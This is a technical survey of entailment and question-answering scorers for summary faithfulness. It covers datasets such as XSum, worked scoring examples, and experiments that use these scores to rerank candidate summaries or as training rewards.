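# Entailment and question-answering scores as rewards and rerankers for faithful summaries

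## What is a faithful summary, and how can a model score one?

Automatic summarization turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main information. Extractive systems copy the most important sentences from the source. Abstractive systems write new sentences, which lets them paraphrase, merge and compress. However, an abstractive summary can read well and still contain a name, a number or a cause that the source does not support, an error that copying mostly rules out. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cited studies in which up to 30 percent of abstractive summaries had such errors.

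A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it. Faithfulness is also called factual consistency or attribution. People can check it by reading both texts, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers have built models, called scorers, that take a source and a summary and return a number for how faithful the summary is. The two classic designs are based on older language tasks, textual entailment and question answering. Scorers were first used to compare summarization systems, and developers later used them to pick the best of several summaries or to train the summarizer. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used models that are small by the standards of 2026.

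### Faithfulness, truth and relevance

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, even if the source is wrong. If a newspaper article misprints a death toll, a faithful summary repeats the error. The reverse case is more common, where a summary adds background that is correct but missing from the source. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls such a summary accurate but inconsistent.

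Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish two kinds of unfaithful content. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it. A survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, gives an example with both. The source is a news report of a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca, with no immediate reports of injuries. The unfaithful summary places the earthquake in central Italy (intrinsic) and reports at least seven deaths (extrinsic).

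Researchers disagree about whether a true fact that the source doesn't support should count as an error in a summary. Maynez and colleagues would allow it because good human summaries also draw on background knowledge; a sports report, for example, is better when its writer understands the game. *TRUE* (2022), which compares twelve scorers on eleven datasets, adopts the strict definition and counts it as an error, because judging whether a claim is true depends on the checker's knowledge and beliefs, while judging whether a given text supports it is a narrower and better-defined task. Scorers mostly follow the strict definition, so even one that works as intended will mark down some sentences that a well-informed reader would welcome.

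Relevance is also separate from faithfulness. *QuestEval* (2021) uses human ratings that define consistency as the proportion of facts in the summary that correspond to facts in the source, and relevance as the ratio between important and excess information. A summary made of one trivial sentence is perfectly faithful if the source supports that sentence. Measuring what a text leaves out requires a different metric, and *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) adapts both the entailment and the question-answering designs for that purpose.

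### Two news datasets, and what one of them teaches

Nearly all the early experiments used two collections of English news. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from those two outlets with the bullet-point highlights that editors wrote for them. XSum comes from *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018). It contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, and uses the introductory sentence of each as the summary and the rest as the source.

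A system can do well on CNN/DailyMail by copying an article's opening sentences, but not on XSum. XSum summaries average 23 words, against 46 for CNN and 55 for the Daily Mail. About 83 percent of the two-word sequences in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with about 54 percent for CNN and the Daily Mail. *FEQA* (2020) reports that extractive summarizers, which copy text from the source, are largely faithful, and that factual errors become more frequent as a model's sentences share less with the source.

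The first sentence of a news story, which XSum uses as the reference summary, is not really a summary of the rest. It gives details such as a person's first name, the year or an office that the rest of the story does not repeat, so removing the sentence removes them from the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, ran into this so often that they added the reference summary back to each article before asking people to look for errors. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read the summaries of 500 XSum articles. In 76.9 percent of the references, which were all written by journalists, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported.

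Standard training makes a summarizer more likely to produce each word of these references, given the article and the words before it, whether or not the article supports that word. When a reference includes a first name that is missing from the article, the model can learn that a name belongs there but not which name to write. The four systems in the study by Maynez and colleagues hallucinated in 73 to 79 percent of their summaries, close to the rate of the references, but their additions were much less often true. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9 percent were faithful, and only another 7.8 percent were unfaithful yet factual in the judgment of all three annotators. The training data do not fully explain the systems' errors, since intrinsic errors appeared in 17 to 20 percent of their summaries but in only 7.4 percent of the references.

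### Scoring by entailment

Textual entailment, or natural language inference (NLI), is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. An entailment model assigns probabilities, which sum to 1, to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. To score a summary, the source is used as the premise, the summary as the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment as the score. The neutral label matters because most extrinsic hallucinations are unsupported by the source but don't contradict it. Any probability assigned to neutral lowers the score just as probability assigned to contradiction does.

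Kryściński and colleagues applied an entailment model directly to summary sentences, with full articles as premises, and it did little better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful examples, was 51.5 percent, while guessing scores 50. Laban and colleagues attributed this to length. Entailment datasets consist mostly of single sentences, and a model trained only on sentences gives erratic results on a whole article. In their example, the model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support.

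Their remedy was to split both texts into sentences and run the model on every pair. Write $E_{ij}$ for the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. For each of the $N$ summary sentences the simpler of their two scorers keeps the best-supporting source sentence, and it then averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

In the illustration, no source sentence entailed the bad sentence with a probability above 0.04, and the score fell to 0.67. A second version replaces the maximum with a small learned layer that uses the whole distribution of support for each summary sentence.

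Splitting may account for less of the improvement than the illustration suggests. For an entailment model with ordinary training data, comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts raised balanced accuracy on six datasets from 56.4 to 70.3 percent. For a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset of claims built from Wikipedia revisions, the same change left accuracy at 72.1 percent. *TRUE* later found that an 11-billion-parameter entailment model reading whole texts did as well as the sentence-pair method. Splitting seems to be useful mainly for weak entailment models.

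Kryściński and colleagues had already argued that checking sentence against sentence is insufficient, because a summary sentence may merge several source sentences, and a source sentence may contain a pronoun that refers to something in another sentence.

### Scoring by questions

A QA-based score uses a different intuition, that a question about a faithful summary should have the same answer in the summary and in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis turned this into a scorer named QAGS, which has four steps.

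1. Pick answers. A language-processing tool extracts names and noun phrases from the summary, ten per summary.
2. Generate questions. A second model writes questions to which those phrases are the answers. QAGS generates 100, discards duplicates, fragments and questions that its answering model finds unanswerable, and keeps the 20 most probable.
3. Answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The answering model may also return "no answer".
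4. Compare the two answers by word overlap and average over all questions.

F1 measures the word overlap between two answers. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the first answer's words that occur in the second and the share of the second answer's words that occur in the first. Identical answers score 1, and answers with no words in common score 0.

All questions come from the summary, so omitting a fact doesn't lower the score, which is right if the aim is to measure faithfulness alone. The questions also help a reader locate errors. For a summary that changed the name of the attacker in a London stabbing, QAGS generated a question about the attacker's name. The answer was "Usman Khan" based on the article and "Faisal Khan" based on the summary.

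On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of correctness, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. On XSum, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17.

### A worked example

Here is an invented source: "The city council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Road bridge for repairs. Engineers found cracks in its supports in March. Buses will use Station Street until the work ends." A summarizer produces two candidates, the field's term for alternative outputs for the same input.

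- Candidate A: "The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs. Buses will use Station Street."
- Candidate B: "The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs. The work will end in June."

B is unfaithful, since the source gives no end date. An entailment model might produce probabilities like these (the numbers are invented too):

| Source sentence | "The council will close…" (A and B) | "Buses will use…" (A) | "The work will end…" (B) |
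|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Council vote | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2. Cracks | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3. Buses | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Best support | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Candidate A scores (0.96 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.965, and candidate B scores (0.96 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.53.

For the QA-based score, suppose the question generator writes these questions:

| Question | From the summary | From the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
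| Who will close the bridge? (A and B) | council | city council | 0.67 |
| What will the council close? (A and B) | Mill Road bridge | Mill Road bridge | 1 |
| What will use Station Street? (A) | buses | buses | 1 |
| Which street will buses use? (A) | Station Street | Station Street | 1 |
| When will the work end? (B) | June | no answer | 0 |

A averages 0.92 and B averages 0.56. Both scorers rank the candidates correctly, but the QA-based scorer wrongly lowers both candidates' scores because they have "council" where the source has "city council".

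A third sentence shows how the methods can fail together: "The council will close a bridge with cracked supports." The source supports it, but only when its first two sentences are read together, because the "its" in the second can't be understood without the first. Pairing the summary sentence with any single source sentence would therefore not give a high entailment probability. When the question is what the council will close, the answer is "bridge" from the summary and "Mill Road bridge" from the source, which gives an F1 of 0.5.

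### What each kind misses, and what combining them gains

Entailment models tend to rely on shared vocabulary, so a sentence that rearranges the source's words incorrectly can still look entailed. Huang and colleagues list this among the reasons off-the-shelf models transfer poorly to summaries. Maynez and colleagues point out that a summarizer can game the score completely by copying, because a document always entails its own first sentence.

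A QA-based scorer first chooses answers to ask about, and this choice limits which errors it can catch. If the answers are names and noun phrases, the questions test those, and the scorer can miss an error in how they relate. *TRUE* gives an example in which police had questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary said she "worked illegally". Most of the generated questions had the same answer in both texts, so the score stayed high. Errors from each step of the pipeline also accumulate. When Wang, Cho and Lewis checked 400 questions on XSum by hand, they found that the model had answered 32.5 percent of them wrongly from the article. In another 8 percent of cases, both answers were right but worded differently.

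Early comparisons of the two designs contradicted each other. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated with human faithfulness labels at 0.43, and their own QA-based score at 0.04. Wang, Cho and Lewis found that QAGS outperformed entailment models. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, attributed the disagreement to differences in baseline models, text unit size and datasets, and they rebuilt the QA pipeline part by part to see which parts matter. The choice of answering model made little difference. Restricting answers to named entities, instead of all noun phrases, cut balanced accuracy from 77.5 to 66.4 percent. Requiring answers to match exactly, instead of using a learned similarity measure, cut it from 77.5 to 68.4 percent.

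The best configuration, QAFactEval, reached 77.8 percent on the test data, compared with 75.7 for the best entailment scorer in the comparison and 68.2 for QuestEval, an earlier QA-based scorer. Fabbri and colleagues then fed the QA and entailment scores into a small network. This combination reached 78.3 percent when trained on artificial data and 79.5 when trained on human labels from each dataset. These modest gains over QAFactEval suggest that the two kinds of scorer make partly different mistakes, since using the same human labels with either scorer alone brought no improvement.

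*TRUE* supports the same conclusion with a simpler method, averaging two entailment scores and one QA-based score. It measured how reliably a scorer ranks a faithful text above an unfaithful one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The averaged score reached 86.0, compared with 81.5 for the best single scorer.

All of these scorers miss some errors. Averaging over sentences or questions dilutes the effect of a single small error in an otherwise sound text, and every leading scorer in *TRUE* did worse on sources longer than about 200 words. On the XSum portion of the benchmark that Fabbri and colleagues used, the combined scorer reached 60.9 percent, which is not far above guessing. XSum is also the dataset where unfaithful summaries are most common.

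### Other scorers in the literature

The experiments on selection and training also use several other scorers. FactCC, by Kryściński and colleagues, is a classifier trained on artificial errors. Simple rules created these errors by swapping names, numbers or pronouns in sentences from news articles, or by inserting a "not". DAE, from Goyal and Durrett's *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), scores whether the source text entails each grammatical link between two words of the summary, such as a verb and its object, and averages the results. The version in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) rejects a summary if a single link fails.

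QuestEval generates questions from both the summary and the source and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, so its score mixes faithfulness with coverage of important content. It remains in use, and *QFS-Composer* (2026), on summarization for less-resourced languages, describes both QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the QAGS design to dialogue and uses an entailment model to compare answers, so that "LA" can match "Los Angeles". BS-Fact measures how closely each word of the summary matches some word of the source, using the numerical representations that a language model assigns to words in context.

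An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted with the source and the summary to give a verdict or a grade, without any special pipeline. The 2023 survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* already listed such methods as a third family beside entailment and question answering.

These scorers differ in speed as much as in accuracy. Laban and colleagues timed several on one graphics processor. Their sentence-pair scorer processed about 430 documents a minute, while the two QA-based scorers they tested processed 23 and 34. The difference hardly matters for a one-off evaluation, but a training run may need a score for every summary the model generates.

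### Where candidates come from, and where a score can act

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding method selects one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial summaries at every step, extends each, and ends with $k$ finished summaries ranked by probability. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Nucleus sampling, a common variant, draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9. Beam search and repeated sampling both produce a pool of candidate summaries.

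The choice of decoding method affects faithfulness before any scorer is applied. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, compared beam search, greedy decoding and nucleus sampling on the summarizer BART. On CNN/DailyMail, the FactCC scores were 84 for beam search with ten beams, 70 for greedy decoding and 54 for nucleus sampling. On XSum the differences were small, and greedy decoding scored slightly higher than beam search on FactCC. Sampling came last on both datasets. Sampled summaries are more varied than those from beam search, but less faithful on average.

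Given a pool $C$ of candidates for a source $x$ and a scorer $s$, reranking returns the candidate with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} s(x, y)$$

Reranking does not change the summarizer. It can only return a candidate already in the pool, and it requires generating and scoring $k$ candidates for each summary.

Alternatively, the score can change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning the score becomes the reward, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that summaries from the model $p_\theta$ score higher on average:

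$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[s(x, y)\right]$$

In preference optimization, the score only decides which of two candidates to mark as better, and the model trains on the pairs. Either way, the scoring happens during training, and the finished model can write a single summary without a scorer. The two uses can also be combined. Wan and colleagues used a scorer to guide decoding, then trained a second model to imitate those summaries with greedy decoding, which cut the time per summary to as little as a sixth.

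In the bridge example, a reranker would return candidate A, and a training step would make A more probable and B less probable. Suppose the pool also held a candidate consisting only of "Buses will use Station Street." Its entailment score would be 0.97 and its QA-based score 1, both above candidate A's, though it leaves out the closure of the bridge. A reranker would return it for this one article, whereas training on the same scores would push the model toward short, safe, uninformative summaries of every article.

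## Does choosing the best-scored candidate give more faithful summaries?

Reranking helps only if the scorer can distinguish faithful candidates from unfaithful ones by the same model, and the two often differ by just a few words. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) was the first to test this with entailment models. It reordered a summarizer's candidates for CNN/DailyMail articles by entailment score, and people checked whether the new first choice was correct. Each summary sentence received the highest entailment probability that any source sentence gave it, and the summary's score was the average over its sentences. *SummaC* used the same sentence-pair formula two years later.

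### The 2019 experiment

Crowdworkers saw each summary one sentence at a time beside the full article and marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear given the article. Contradictions and unsupported additions both counted as incorrect, and one incorrect sentence made the whole summary incorrect. A statistical model merged the labels, giving more weight to reliable workers. To find out how many workers they needed, the researchers compared the merged labels with those of two lab members on 50 summaries. Agreement levelled off at nine workers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect).

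They first used this method to check three summarizers on 100 articles. The least abstractive one made errors in 8 percent of its summaries, and the two more abstractive ones in 25 and 26 percent. They chose the one with errors in 26 percent for reranking because its version of beam search gives more varied candidates.

The test used 200 articles, with five candidate summaries for each drawn from a beam of 100. Workers labelled all 1,000 summaries as correct or incorrect. The results cover only the 107 articles whose candidates included both a correct and an incorrect summary, because the choice of candidate can't affect correctness in the others. "Fixed" counts the articles where a correct summary replaced an incorrect one in first place, and "broken" counts the reverse.

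| Order of candidates | Incorrect first choice | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 42.1% | | |
| Random | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

The first four entailment models are older neural networks, and BERT was then a new pretrained language model. Two of the older models did worse than the beam search order, and the other two improved on it by three or four articles. BERT cut the number of incorrect first choices from 45 to 30. If each changed verdict were a coin flip, a split as uneven as BERT's 25 to 10 would occur less than 2 percent of the time, whereas a split like 23 to 20 would be common. BERT still made two thirds as many errors as the beam search order, although every one of these articles had a correct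 candidate.

The researchers next used ESIM to rerank all 100 candidates in each beam for the 100 test articles. Incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 percent, with 11 articles fixed and 14 broken. The researchers did not run BERT, their best-ranking model, on the test set because the fine-tuned version was not available when they did the manual evaluation. Later papers sometimes misreport this. Wan and colleagues, for example, attribute the increase to the best-ranking model. ESIM had barely helped on the first set of articles, and the split of 11 to 14 is well within what chance would produce. The test therefore shows that a weak entailment model does not help with reranking, but not whether BERT would have helped.

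Reranking with ESIM was also harder on the test set because there were 100 candidates instead of five, so an incorrect summary had more chances to get a high score by accident.

### Why shared words mislead the scorer

One source sentence in the study states that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife was opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate sentence correctly states that the house was built for Fraser and his wife. Another states that it was built for inspection a day after his death. The mistake is obvious to a human reader, but all five entailment models gave the incorrect sentence a probability of at least 96 percent. InferSent gave it 99 percent and the correct sentence 34 percent. Only BERT scored the correct sentence higher, at 99 percent against 96.

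Both candidate sentences are formed by deleting words from the source. The incorrect one keeps "was built for", skips about a dozen words, and continues with "inspection". All of its words appear in the source in the same order, so a model that relies on word overlap has no basis for rejecting it. Summarizers that compress sentences often make this kind of error. Falke and colleagues found that the two more abstractive systems in particular tended to join a subject and an object from different parts of a complex sentence.

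A separate test of entailment models used 373 source sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence on the same content. The best model, ESIM, preferred the incorrect sentence in 32.4 percent of cases, compared with 35.9 percent for BERT and 16.1 percent for crowdworkers.

The training data are one possible cause. The standard entailment datasets contain regularities that let a model guess the label without much reasoning. Adversarial NLI is a dataset built to prevent this. Over three rounds of increasing difficulty, people wrote examples that fooled a current model. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes and Herudek, 2020) added the dataset's roughly 163,000 training examples to ordinary training and repeated the test on the 373 pairs. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 75.3 percent for BERT. For two of BERT's successors, it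 rose from 79.4 to 81.0 percent (XLNet) and from 78.6 to 82.6 percent (RoBERTa), the latter close to the crowdworkers' 83.9 percent.

The new data probably explain only part of the improvement. With ordinary training alone, BERT scored seven points higher than it had in the 2019 study. Barrantes and Herudek could not explain this difference, which is larger than any gain from the adversarial examples. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa also helped more than the new data did. Some of the remaining errors are again deletions. In one source, a man named Saleh describes a masked militant who appears in beheading videos. RoBERTa strongly preferred the incorrect summary, which omits the militant and makes Saleh the one who appears in the videos.

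The study did not rerank whole summaries, and a model's accuracy on sentence pairs does not reliably predict how well it reranks. Among the 2019 models, ESIM was the best on sentence pairs, but BERT was far better at choosing among summaries.

### Combining several scorers

Instead of an entailment model trained on general data, Wan and colleagues reranked with scorers designed for summaries. They used four: FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and BS-Fact. To combine them, they fitted a linear regression to human judgments of faithfulness from FactCollect, a collection of four annotated datasets. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the result is

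$$0.29\,\text{FactCC} - 0.29\,\text{DAE} + 1.97\,\text{BS-Fact} + 0.94\,\text{QuestEval} - 1.91$$

DAE has a negative weight because it is an error rate, the share of summaries it rejects. On human-labelled XSum summaries, this composite correlated at 0.31 with the human judgments, compared with 0.20 for the best single scorer. A plain average of the four scorers reached 0.30, so most of the gain came from combining the scorers and very little from fitting the weights.

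The summarizer was BART with ten beams, and the reranker chose among the ten candidates. Wan and colleagues also reranked with each scorer alone. These are the results on XSum, in percent:

| Candidate chosen by | FactCC (higher is better) | DAE error (lower is better) | QuestEval (higher is better) | BS-Fact (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search order | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 | 89.45 |
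| FactCC | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 | 89.44 |
| DAE | 23.27 | 50.82 | 37.28 | 89.54 |
| QuestEval | 23.07 | 60.35 | 41.17 | 89.61 |
| BS-Fact | 22.10 | 56.33 | 37.98 | 90.15 |
| Composite | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 | 89.79 |

Choosing candidates by the composite improved all four scores, also on CNN/DailyMail, where FactCC rose from 84.23 to 90.27 and the DAE error rate fell from 3.30 to 1.92. However, the composite includes all four scores, so picking the candidate with the highest composite will tend to improve them whether or not the summaries have become more faithful.

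A fairer test needs a held-out scorer, one that played no part in the selection. Each row for a single scorer has three of these. Choosing by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 19 points and left the other three where they were. If FactCC had picked out more faithful summaries, at least one of the other scores should have improved. Choosing by BS-Fact gave better evidence of a real gain: the DAE error rate fell by seven points and QuestEval rose by almost one, though FactCC dropped slightly.

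FactCC contributes more to the composite's improvement than any other component. Based on the formula and the scores in the table, it accounts for about two fifths of the rise, while BS-Fact accounts for about 6 percent. But FactCC's correlation with human judgments on XSum was only 0.07. Some of the composite's improvement is probably real, and human raters did find more error-free XSum summaries after reranking, but FactCC's rise from 22.97 to 40.11 is little help in estimating how much of it is real.

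The same formula also improved every faithfulness score on WikiHow, a dataset of how-to articles that has no annotations in FactCollect. So the reranker still finds high-scoring candidates on a different kind of text, but the evaluation again used the scorers in the formula.

### What the pool contains

To see how much a reranker could gain from the candidate pool, Wan and colleagues varied the number of beams and recorded the top candidate's score and the best score in the pool for each scorer. The top candidate's score hardly changed. On XSum, its QuestEval score was 36.82 with two beams and 37.05 with ten. The best QuestEval score in the pool kept rising, reaching 41.17 with ten beams.

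It is plausible that larger pools of candidates contain more faithful summaries, as the paper concludes, but the fact that the top score rises with pool size is weak evidence for it. The highest of ten scores tends to exceed the highest of two even if the scorer assigns them at random.

The figures are more informative as an upper limit on what reranking can achieve. Reranking the ten candidates with DAE still left an error rate of 50.82 percent. By DAE's standards, about half of the XSum articles had no error-free candidate, so no reranker could have chosen one. Lookahead, which applies a scorer while the model is still writing, is one way around this limit.

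Another option is to generate a more varied pool of candidates, but these tend to score lower. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compares decoding methods using AlignScore, a scorer trained to judge whether passages of a document support each summary sentence. For a LLaMA model on XSum, the first candidate from beam search scored 86.1 and the second 85.3, while random samples averaged about 67. For BART, the figures were 61.9, 61.5 and about 19. Beam candidates score well but are nearly equal, at least at the top of the list. Random samples give the reranker more to choose from, but it has to find one that scores far above their average to beat ordinary beam search.

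Beam candidates also tend to repeat one another. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking*, matched each candidate to the source clauses it drew on. With every standard decoding method, some candidates drew on exactly the same set of clauses. Diverse beam search, which penalizes repetition between groups of candidates, produced the most distinct sets, but its later candidates overlapped less and less with the reference summary. Adams and colleagues instead had one model select several different sets of clauses and a second model write one summary from each. After reranking, these summaries were more relevant in both automatic and human evaluations. The study deliberately did not address faithfulness, so it remains unknown whether such a pool also contains more faithful summaries.

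### Adding corrected candidates

Researchers can also add candidates that the summarizer never wrote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, started from the observation that many extrinsic hallucinations in XSum are names or numbers. Their method has three steps.

1. Find names and quantities in the summary that do not occur in the source.
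2. Make variants of the summary by replacing each of these with something of the same type from the source, such as a date with a date.
3. Score the original and all the variants with a classifier, and return the highest.

One BART summary stated that Ban Ki-moon was elected to a second term as UN secretary-general in 2007, a year the article never mentions. The method replaced the year with 21 June 2011, the date in the article.

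Ordinary entailment models did not choose well among variants that differ by only a word or two, so Chen and colleagues trained their own classifier. They took XSum references whose names and numbers all occur in the article, and corrupted them by the same kind of swap. The classifier learned to accept the originals and reject the corrupted versions. An additional loss term penalized it unless the original $\hat{y}_+$ scored higher than the corrupted version $\hat{y}_-$ by at least a margin $\gamma$:

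$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; \hat{y}_- - \hat{y}_+ + \gamma)$$

The method changed 13.3 percent of BART's summaries on XSum. In 38.4 percent of cases there was nothing to replace or no suitable replacement, and in the rest the classifier preferred the original. Two expert annotators judged 95 of the changed summaries before and after the change:

| | Faithful | Extrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
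|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.8% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| After | 59.5% | 9.2% | 29.1% |

This is a large improvement for the summaries that the method changed, and it amounts to about five more faithful summaries per 100 articles over the whole test set. FEQA, a QA-based score held out for evaluation, rose only slightly on the changed summaries, from 22.5 to 25.6 percent of questions answered correctly.

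Intrinsic hallucinations rise because the method takes every replacement from the source, so a wrong replacement attaches a real detail to the wrong thing. One summary said that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl died at 87, which is true but was not in the article. The method changed the age to 39, a number the article used for something else. Another summary correctly mentioned three fugitives, a number the article implied but did not state, and the method changed it to two.

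### Rerankers trained on reference summaries

The scorers so far compare a candidate with the source. A reranker can also learn from reference summaries what a good candidate looks like. The best-known example is *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022), which is built on RoBERTa. It reads the source and one candidate together and predicts whether that candidate is the best match for the reference. It needs references only during training, when the main measure of a match is ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap between a summary and a reference.

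Such a reranker needs to be trained on realistic candidates, but a summarizer's output is unusually good on articles it was trained on. Ravaut and colleagues therefore split the training data in half, trained a summarizer on each half, and used each one to generate candidates for the other half.

On CNN/DailyMail, the top-ranked candidate from diverse beam search had a ROUGE-1 score (overlap of single words) of 44.56. The best of 15 candidates would have scored 54.30. SummaReranker's choice scored 46.86, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain. With 30 candidates from two decoding methods, it reached 47.16, taking 38 milliseconds per candidate. On XSum the score rose much less, from 47.33 to 48.12.

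A higher ROUGE score does not make a summary more faithful. Most XSum references contain unsupported details, so a reranker that predicts overlap with them can favour a candidate because it also contains unsupported details. Ravaut and colleagues asked three graduate students whether the reranked or the original summary was more faithful, for 50 articles from each of three datasets. On average, the students preferred the reranked summary more often, with ties allowed. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and in the paper's example the reranked summary is better because it includes an important point that the original omits, not because it corrects an error.

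In radiology, the reference summary defines correctness more directly. A report has a long "findings" section, which describes what is on the image, and a short "impression", which summarizes what matters. *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reranked machine-written impressions of chest X-rays. It measured quality with the RadGraph score, which extracts medical facts from the generated impression and the radiologist's, then computes an F1 score for their overlap. A fact is an observation or body part, with its status (such as "definitely absent") and whether it is linked to another item.

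The radiologist's impression is not available when the system is in use, so the reranker uses a BART model trained to predict the list of facts in the impression from the list of facts in the findings. It then returns the candidate whose facts overlap most with the predicted list.

| Choice among ten candidates | RadGraph score |
|---|---|
| Beam search order | 44.3 |
| Most overlap with the findings | 38.2 |
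| Most overlap with the predicted impression | 53.2 |
| Best possible choice | 60.1 |

Reranking candidates by their overlap with the source findings gave worse results than no reranking. Findings contain many facts that an impression should leave out, so a candidate that repeats more of them moves further from what the radiologist would write. This comparison doesn't show that checking against the source is useless for faithfulness, because an entailment score, unlike this overlap score, does not penalize a summary for omitting things.

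Xie and colleagues call their goal factual consistency, but the RadGraph score measures both faithfulness and the choice of what to report. In one of their examples, the radiologist wrote that there was no evidence of an acute cardiopulmonary process. Beam search ranked "Unremarkable chest radiographic examination" first, which also reports nothing wrong. Its RadGraph score is 0 because it shares no extracted facts with the radiologist's sentence.

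### Choosing among summaries from large language models

Large language models have made reranking easier to set up, because the same kind of model can write the candidates and score them. Reranking with these models is usually called best-of-N. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), one method has a model grade three candidate summaries and return the one with the highest grade. Faithfulness counts for 35 percent of the grade, coverage for another 35, and coherence and concision for 15 each. Giving coverage the same weight as faithfulness guards against the short, safe summaries that a pure faithfulness score would prefer, but it also lets a fuller summary win despite an unsupported claim. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) instead uses an entailment-based scorer to find which of 16 Llama-3 summaries agrees best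 with the others.

How often do current scorers pick the right candidate? Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-Refine*, ran a test much like that of 2019. They used summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and council meetings (MeetingBank) by five systems, with human labels for every sentence. From these they selected cases where only one of the five summaries was faithful, and mixed it with two, three or four unfaithful ones. These are the shares of cases in which each scorer ranked the faithful summary first:

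| Scorer | MediaSum, 2 unfaithful | MediaSum, 4 unfaithful | MeetingBank, 2 unfaithful | MeetingBank, 4 unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| AlignScore | 56.7% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| MiniCheck | 56.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 53.8% | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.6% | 53.8% | 78.1% | 56.3% |

MiniCheck, like AlignScore, is a small model trained to check claims against a document. All four scorers did much better than chance but still often chose an unfaithful summary. With four unfaithful alternatives, the two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right only a little more than half the time. On MeetingBank, both of the small specialized scorers did better. Letting GPT-4o and Claude discuss their choices raised accuracy to 92.3 percent on MediaSum with two unfaithful summaries, but with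 four it was only 45.5 percent. These percentages are based on roughly 30 cases per dataset, so small differences mean little. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer models may well choose better.

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) reports the most complete recent experiment. The task was to summarize what one political side argues, given several opinion articles. Before reranking, they tested the scorers on 370 summaries built by mixing points the articles make with points from the opposing side or reversed versions of real points, so they knew which points were faithful. For each pair of summaries of the same articles, they checked whether a scorer gave the more faithful one a higher score.

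AlignScore picked the better summary in 77 percent of pairs. SummaC, a leading entailment scorer in 2021, did so in 32 percent, which is worse than guessing. An LLM judge had the highest correlation with the true scores, at 0.71, but picked the better summary in only 54 percent of pairs. This may be because it grades on a five-point scale, which gives no basis for choosing between two summaries with the same grade. A scorer can therefore do well on correlation, the usual measure, and still be a poor reranker.

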